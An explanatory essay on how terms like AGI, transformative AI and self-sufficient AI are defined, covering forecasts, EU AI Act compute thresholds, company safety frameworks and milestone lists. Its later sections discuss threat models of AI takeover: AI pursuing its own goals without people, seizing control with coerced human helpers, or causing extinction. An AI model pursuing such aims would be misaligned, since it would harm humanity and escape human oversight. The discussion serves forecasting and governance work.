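- Severe depressions don't: 95%.

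The product is 0.4%. One can see how much the definition contributes by dropping its requirements one after another and leaving the other probabilities as they are:

| Requirements | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| all ten | 0.4% |
| without enough chips and power for use at scale | 0.9% |
| also without robots | 1.4% |
| also without the limit on cost | 9% |
| also without learning faster than people | 23% |

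The contest's judges had put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%, so the last two rows are close to or within their range. The calculation is rough, because dropping one requirement would change other probabilities. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect strict regulation partly because cheap AGI would threaten people's jobs.

Requiring use at scale is the most debatable part of their reading, but it only halves the result. The limit on cost lowers it much more. They estimate that the computers of 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain, and expect hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years, so better software would have to make up the difference. They are very unsure how much computing AGI would need compared with a brain, so a reader could reasonably replace the 16% with a much higher figure.

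They accept that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, but think they have avoided the usual mistakes. They say their estimate applies to arguments that AI is dangerous because it does huge amounts of ordinary work, which makes its cost and scale important. The 0.4% is not a reason to dismiss the danger that AI could do one exceptional thing, such as designing a weapon that kills everyone, because it would only have to do that once and the cost would hardly matter.

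### What can a regulator check in advance?

A forecaster can leave a definition somewhat vague, but a company needs to know whether a law applies to the model it is training. That is hard to tell if the law refers only to effects. *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (MIT FutureTech, GlobeNewswire, 2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause catastrophe, defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of doing so if nobody took further action. Such judgements can help governments set priorities, but they don't show which models a law should cover.

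The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines an effect with criteria that are easier to check. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk that has a significant impact on the European market because of a model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and able to spread widely through the products that companies build on them.

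However, the duties apply before any harm occurs. A model falls under the rules if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. They then have to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

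Each step away from the effect makes the rule easier to apply but less closely related to what lawmakers care about. Comparing a model with the most advanced models doesn't measure how dangerous any of them are. The computing threshold becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an ability that requires 10²⁵ operations today would require about 4 × 10²³ in three years (10²⁵ / 27), far below the threshold.

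### From a feared harm to a test

AI companies make a similar substitution in their safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI then considers how a model might cause such harm and which ability it would need. For biological weapons, a model reaches one threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. A company can study this before release by asking the model questions, having experts look for dangerous answers, or comparing people who use the model with people who don't.

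Suppose that 100 novices attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work with an ordinary search engine, and 4 succeed. Another 100 attempt it with the AI's help, and 12 succeed. If the company assigned people to the groups at random, it can attribute the difference of eight percentage points to the AI, allowing for chance. An AI's effect on the world economy cannot be measured this way, because there is no control group.

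But it measures only one step towards the harm. The number of deaths would also depend on how many people wanted to make a weapon, whether they could obtain the materials, and how quickly doctors noticed an outbreak. A small improvement in novices' success could be disastrous if there were many potential attackers and defences were weak, while even a large one might do little damage if suppliers refused to sell the materials.

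### What a proxy loses

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people care about. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for laws whose proxies don't match their goals. One of its examples is the US export controls of the 1990s on "high-performance computers", initially those that could perform 195 million theoretical operations a second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to raise the limit six times within a decade, and the rule may have harmed American industry without keeping computing power from US adversaries.

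The Outer Space Treaty, which aimed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. AI developers might find similar gaps in AI rules. For example, a company could keep a model's training just under a computing threshold, then improve its answers by using more computing power to produce each one.

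Capability tests can also mislead about what AI does in practice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that can be marked automatically. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predicted. If he is right, a rule based on such tests could impose duties before a model can do much in the real world. Other tests could understate what a model can do, because developers may not look for the ability that matters, as when nobody recognises that a system is prepotent.

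Even so, there is a good case for accepting these losses when the harm would be hard to reverse, because a test that is sometimes wrong can be more useful than a perfect measurement made a year late. OpenAI could place GPT-6 Astra at its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity before releasing it because the threshold concerns what the model can do. By contrast, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns an effect on the pace of AI progress, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading its report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

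Mistakes are also less serious if the proxy only determines which models get a closer look. Under the AI Act, a developer can argue that a model above the computing threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one, based partly on how many businesses use it. The Commission can also change the threshold. Because the law states the effect it is meant to prevent, officials can compare the proxy with that effect when they revise it, and they can use reports of serious incidents to see where it has failed.

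Rules can still use effects directly when the harm is limited. Courts routinely make companies pay for accidents after they happen, and the prospect of paying gives developers a reason to be careful even about dangers that no test covers. But compensation requires proof that the AI caused the harm, a company with enough money to pay for it, and working courts, which might not exist after a catastrophe.

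## Would several specific milestones serve better than one term?

Companies and regulators that need a test usually replace a broad term with a narrower question, such as whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon. Some writers think everyone should do the same. They would list several milestones and say what each would change, instead of asking when AGI or transformative AI will arrive.

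### Useful from a distance

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, made this case in 2026. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" because the word covers many related ideas. That vagueness did little harm in the 2000s, when each AI system did one thing, such as filtering spam, and all the ideas in the cloud were so far off that the word gave a useful direction. Similarly, "towards London" is good enough for a driver in Rome but useless to someone in London who is looking for a particular house.

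AI has become superhuman at some tasks while remaining poor at others, so it could meet one definition long before it meets the next. If it had improved evenly, as once seemed possible, perhaps from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner thinks the best systems are now inside the cloud of definitions, where different listeners imagine completely different things when they hear "AGI".

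She finds that people use the word for two purposes. Some use it to predict that the world will change once AI reaches a certain point, and she advises them to name the point and explain why it matters. The table lists her four examples and, for each, something else the prediction depends on.

| Milestone | Change that Toner links to it | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | an explosion in AI's intelligence | progress doesn't run short of computing power or easy ideas |
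| AI as adaptable as people | massive, permanent job loss | the AI is cheap enough, and employers and customers accept it |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI could dispense with people | the AI has aims that people obstruct |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise matters morally | people should treat AI very differently | people recognise that it matters, and act on this |

The last row isn't really a prediction. Conscious AI might give people a reason to change their behaviour without changing it.

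Other people use "AGI" only to mean that AI could still improve a great deal. Toner suggests that they say so directly or use "superintelligence", which is also vague but far enough beyond present AI to indicate a direction. A commenter on her post doubted that the term would stay useful for this, having already seen misleading definitions of it.

The commenter was soon proved right. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports that, until Congress receives a proposed new definition, the word covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, so "superintelligence" now officially covers software that recommends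 films. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk made the same substitution about a month later, when they presented their companies' results.

More precise terms would satisfy only the critics who object to vagueness. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) agree that "AGI" has no precise meaning, but they also think the term helps technology companies avoid accountability while collecting billions in private and public money. A company could use "fully automated AI research" in the same way.

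### Two lists of milestones

Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, would also prefer more precise terms. He picks out six kinds of AI, according to what they could do:

- Automate coding, which is a step towards automating AI research and would earn much of the money to pay for more of it.
- Automate AI research, which could speed up AI progress before AI can do most other jobs.
- Do most economically important remote work at or below the cost of a skilled person, which would also bring in huge revenues.
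- Automate scientific research, which could speed up technology in general.
- Automate the production of what AI itself needs, such as chips, solar panels and software, which could set off an industrial explosion.
- Do most economically important tasks more efficiently than people, including physical ones, which would make human workers economically obsolete.

Coding and remote work are on the list largely because of what they might lead to. Todd acknowledges in a footnote that someone who expects revenue and computing power to drive AI progress, and doubts that AI will speed up its own development, should choose different milestones. The choice of milestones therefore depends on a theory of how AI will develop.

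The AI Futures Project has the most exact list. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses "AGI" only as a loose name for the whole bundle, and otherwise forecasts five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | How the model makes this exact |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | replace all the coders at a leading AI company | with 5% of the company's computing, the AI alone is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
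| Superhuman AI researcher | replace all the researchers too | it chooses and interprets experiments as well as if every researcher were as good as the best one |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | far exceed the best researcher | its lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | with a large company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of present US remote jobs |
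| Artificial superintelligence | far exceed the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | it could do the same jobs, with a lead over the best person twice the best person's lead over the median professional |

The fourth milestone is a stricter version of remote-work AI. It uses a fixed list of present-day jobs, so its threshold does not move as the economy changes. Karnofsky's 2016 definition avoided a moving threshold in much the same way.

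People can't always check whether an AI meets an exact definition. The model measures the gaps between researchers in standard deviations. Suppose the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, roughly as expected for the best of 500 people if ability follows a bell curve. A superintelligent AI researcher would then have to be nine standard deviations above the median. Only about one person in 10¹⁹ would be that good, so there is no known person to compare the AI with. The AI Futures Project deals with this by imagining researchers drawn from an unlimited number of parallel Earths, which gives the model a number to use but no test that a company could run.

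### What counts as automating something?

Even "automated AI research" covers a wide range. Ajeya Cotra distinguishes three thresholds by asking what would happen to a field if all the people stopped working in it:

- Adequacy: machines could still make some progress, however slowly.
- Parity: losing the people would do less damage than losing the machines.
- Supremacy: output would rise, because the people were only getting in the way.

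Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because even the best tractors would produce nothing if nobody could work on farms. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person can no longer improve a computer's play.

Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of progress a month, and would make 60 if it gave up AI. Working without people, its AI reaches adequacy when it could make any progress, parity when it could make more than 60 units a month, and supremacy when it could make more than 100. Cotra once defined full automation of AI research as the point when losing the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, which here means the AI would still make more than 75 units. Todd suggests parity instead, and the automated coder is roughly parity for coding only. All of these are reasonable meanings of "automated", but Cotra thinks that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, the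 choice of definition can easily double or triple the expected wait.

A precise milestone can also be very hard to forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter concerns whether each doubling in the length of task that AI can do is easier than the one before. People who agree on what an automated coder is can therefore disagree by two decades about when to expect one.

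### Self-sufficient AI and the five premises

Cotra has written most about self-sufficient AI, the milestone most closely tied to the fear of human extinction. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every person suddenly dropped dead, starting with the chips, robots, factories and power stations it already had. It would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build replacement robots. In time it would also have to find new materials and sources of energy.

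This makes the premise about arrival very demanding. Cotra still thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. He had visited a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere, but six years later the company was much bigger and the robots were still not everywhere. He expects humanoid robots to take even longer, because they have poor hands and need frequent repairs. He also suspects that if all semiconductor workers disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten.

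Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do this work because it is profitable, and that later systems may learn unfamiliar tasks by reading and by trial and error. Lee's argument seems stronger for the near future, since nobody has built robots that can do the whole range of physical work. But it depends on robots continuing to improve at about the same rate, and Cotra expects AI to speed that up.

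The definition includes part of the premise about use, because an AI isn't self-sufficient while people still build and maintain the power stations, even if it could do that work itself. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls this an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, because they welcome new technology and face little regulation. A definition based on capability alone would hide disagreements about that forecast.

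A population of AI systems could be self-sufficient for centuries while doing whatever people asked of it, so self-sufficiency doesn't show what the systems aim to do. In her introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Luisa Rodriguez explains that he expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction by default because it could pursue its goals better without people. He therefore relies on a claim about the AI's goals as well as one about robots.

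Self-sufficiency makes the premise about control easier to defend, because people could no longer stop the AI by refusing to work for it. They might still be able to stop it by attacking it, just as people can cut down a forest that would survive without them. A self-sufficient AI is therefore not necessarily prepotent. An AI could also be prepotent without being self-sufficient. For example, it could release an unstoppable plague and then shut down a month later for lack of electricity.

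Self-sufficiency removes one reason an AI system would have for keeping people alive, without giving it a reason to kill them. Cotra argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. This holds for systems that want to keep existing and understand what they depend on. A system could cause human extinction much earlier if it didn't care about its own survival, made a mistake, or obeyed a suicidal group.

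Cotra also thinks AI could take control of the world while it still needed people for physical work, so she warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient before introducing safeguards. In her discussion with Lee, she suggests tracking how many people AI needs. She guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions. If it fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough for a takeover. If the number started at 30 million and halved every year, it would reach about 3,700 after 13 years.

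Lee doubts that it could fall so low while people were still needed at all. He expects robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with people still doing the rest in mines, forests and crawl spaces around the world. Researchers could start to settle this now by counting the people who do each job in chip and power production, whereas no similar count could show how close AI is to being "transformative".

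### What a single term can still do

A list of milestones covers only the routes its author thought of. Suppose AI gave governments such complete surveillance that political life changed forever, but people still did most of the research and most jobs. Nothing on Toner's or Todd's list would have happened. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI includes this case, because he deliberately allowed for technologies that consist largely of AI.

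A broad term also keeps attention on the size of the change. An automated coder might transform the world by speeding up AI research, or it might only make software cheaper, and the name doesn't indicate which. Todd likes "transformative AI" for this reason and because it includes systems with narrow abilities, but he complains that it doesn't specify which systems would qualify. The two approaches can be combined by using the broad term for the outcome that matters and the milestones for ways of reaching it, while allowing for routes that nobody has listed.

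The best defence of "AGI" is that generality explains why many effects would arrive together. Todd argues that AI with narrower abilities than people will remain a tool that makes people more productive, as electricity and computers did while growth continued at a steady 2% a year. He thinks AI that could do almost everything people do would be more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species, and could lead to explosive growth, a sudden acceleration of science or the loss of human control. If one ability produces all of these effects, treating them as separate milestones hides their common cause.

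Recent history gives this view some support. In the discussion with Lee, Cotra points out that developers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods, but then automated coding, conversation, essay writing and answering history questions at around the same time by training models on a very broad range of material. She expects the harder physical tasks to follow a similar pattern.

However, milestones reached "around the same time" can still be far enough apart to matter. Many people could hold a fluent conversation with a model years before models could reliably complete a long programming project. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years. That leaves a 40% chance of a longer gap, during which people who had only the word "AGI" would have trouble saying which milestones had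 been reached.

The word has also weakened as more people have used it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about a panel she sat on with investors and technologists. The moderator asked whether AI that can do "everything humans can do" was more likely than not by 2030, and seven or eight people raised their hands, but Cotra did not. She saw this as a sign that the idea had been watered down, since she takes the prospect of such AI more seriously than most people do.

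### Who needs which kind of term?

The best kind of term depends partly on who is using it. Matthijs Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which collects 101 definitions of 69 terms, begins with three reasons to define AI: to build it, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it. It then sorts the terms into four classes, based on whether they describe an AI system's form, how it is built, its effects on society, or a critical ability.

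Transformative AI belongs with the effects, but PASTA and prepotent AI belong with the critical abilities. So even the terms proposed as replacements for "AGI" aren't all interchangeable. The table applies Maas's classes to five groups of users, two of which (forecasters and the public) fall outside his three purposes.

| Users | What they need | Terms that suit them | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
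| Researchers who build AI | a shared technical goal | form or method | may miss effects on society |
| Researchers who study its effects | comparisons with earlier technologies | effects | history may mislead |
| Forecasters | an event whose arrival people can recognise | specific milestones | leaves out unlisted routes |
| Lawmakers | a rule that developers can apply in advance | critical abilities | may miss new dangers |
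| The public | a clear idea of what is at stake | familiar terms, or particular risks | familiar terms carry misleading associations |

Lawmakers have the strictest requirements. Maas cites a list by the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, who wants legal definitions to be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, and to cover neither too much nor too little. Ideally, developers should also be able to tell whether the definition applies before they release a model, or even before they build it. "Transformative AI" does not meet this last requirement because it is defined by its effects. A milestone such as self-sufficient AI does better in principle, but it would be reached far too late to be useful in most rules.

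Having more milestones can also create problems for lawmakers, though. Maas warns that if every danger has its own term, officials and the public may be overwhelmed by the number of terms, and they would still have to decide which dangers deserve attention first. Judges in many countries also interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning. If a law referred to "transformative AI" without defining it, a court might apply it to software that had transformed a single industry, a much smaller change than Karnofsky meant.

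Toner's argument doesn't address one reason for the public to keep using "AGI", which is that leading companies say they are trying to build it. Maas argues that using the companies' own word lets people debate whether society wants this goal at all, even if they doubt that the companies can achieve it. But talk of "when AGI arrives" can also make it sound inevitable, and shift the debate from whether to build it to how to cope with it. Toner would instead convey the stakes with vivid milestones, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Almost anyone could understand that milestone, but by the time it was reached, it would be much too late to decide whether to build the AI that caused it.
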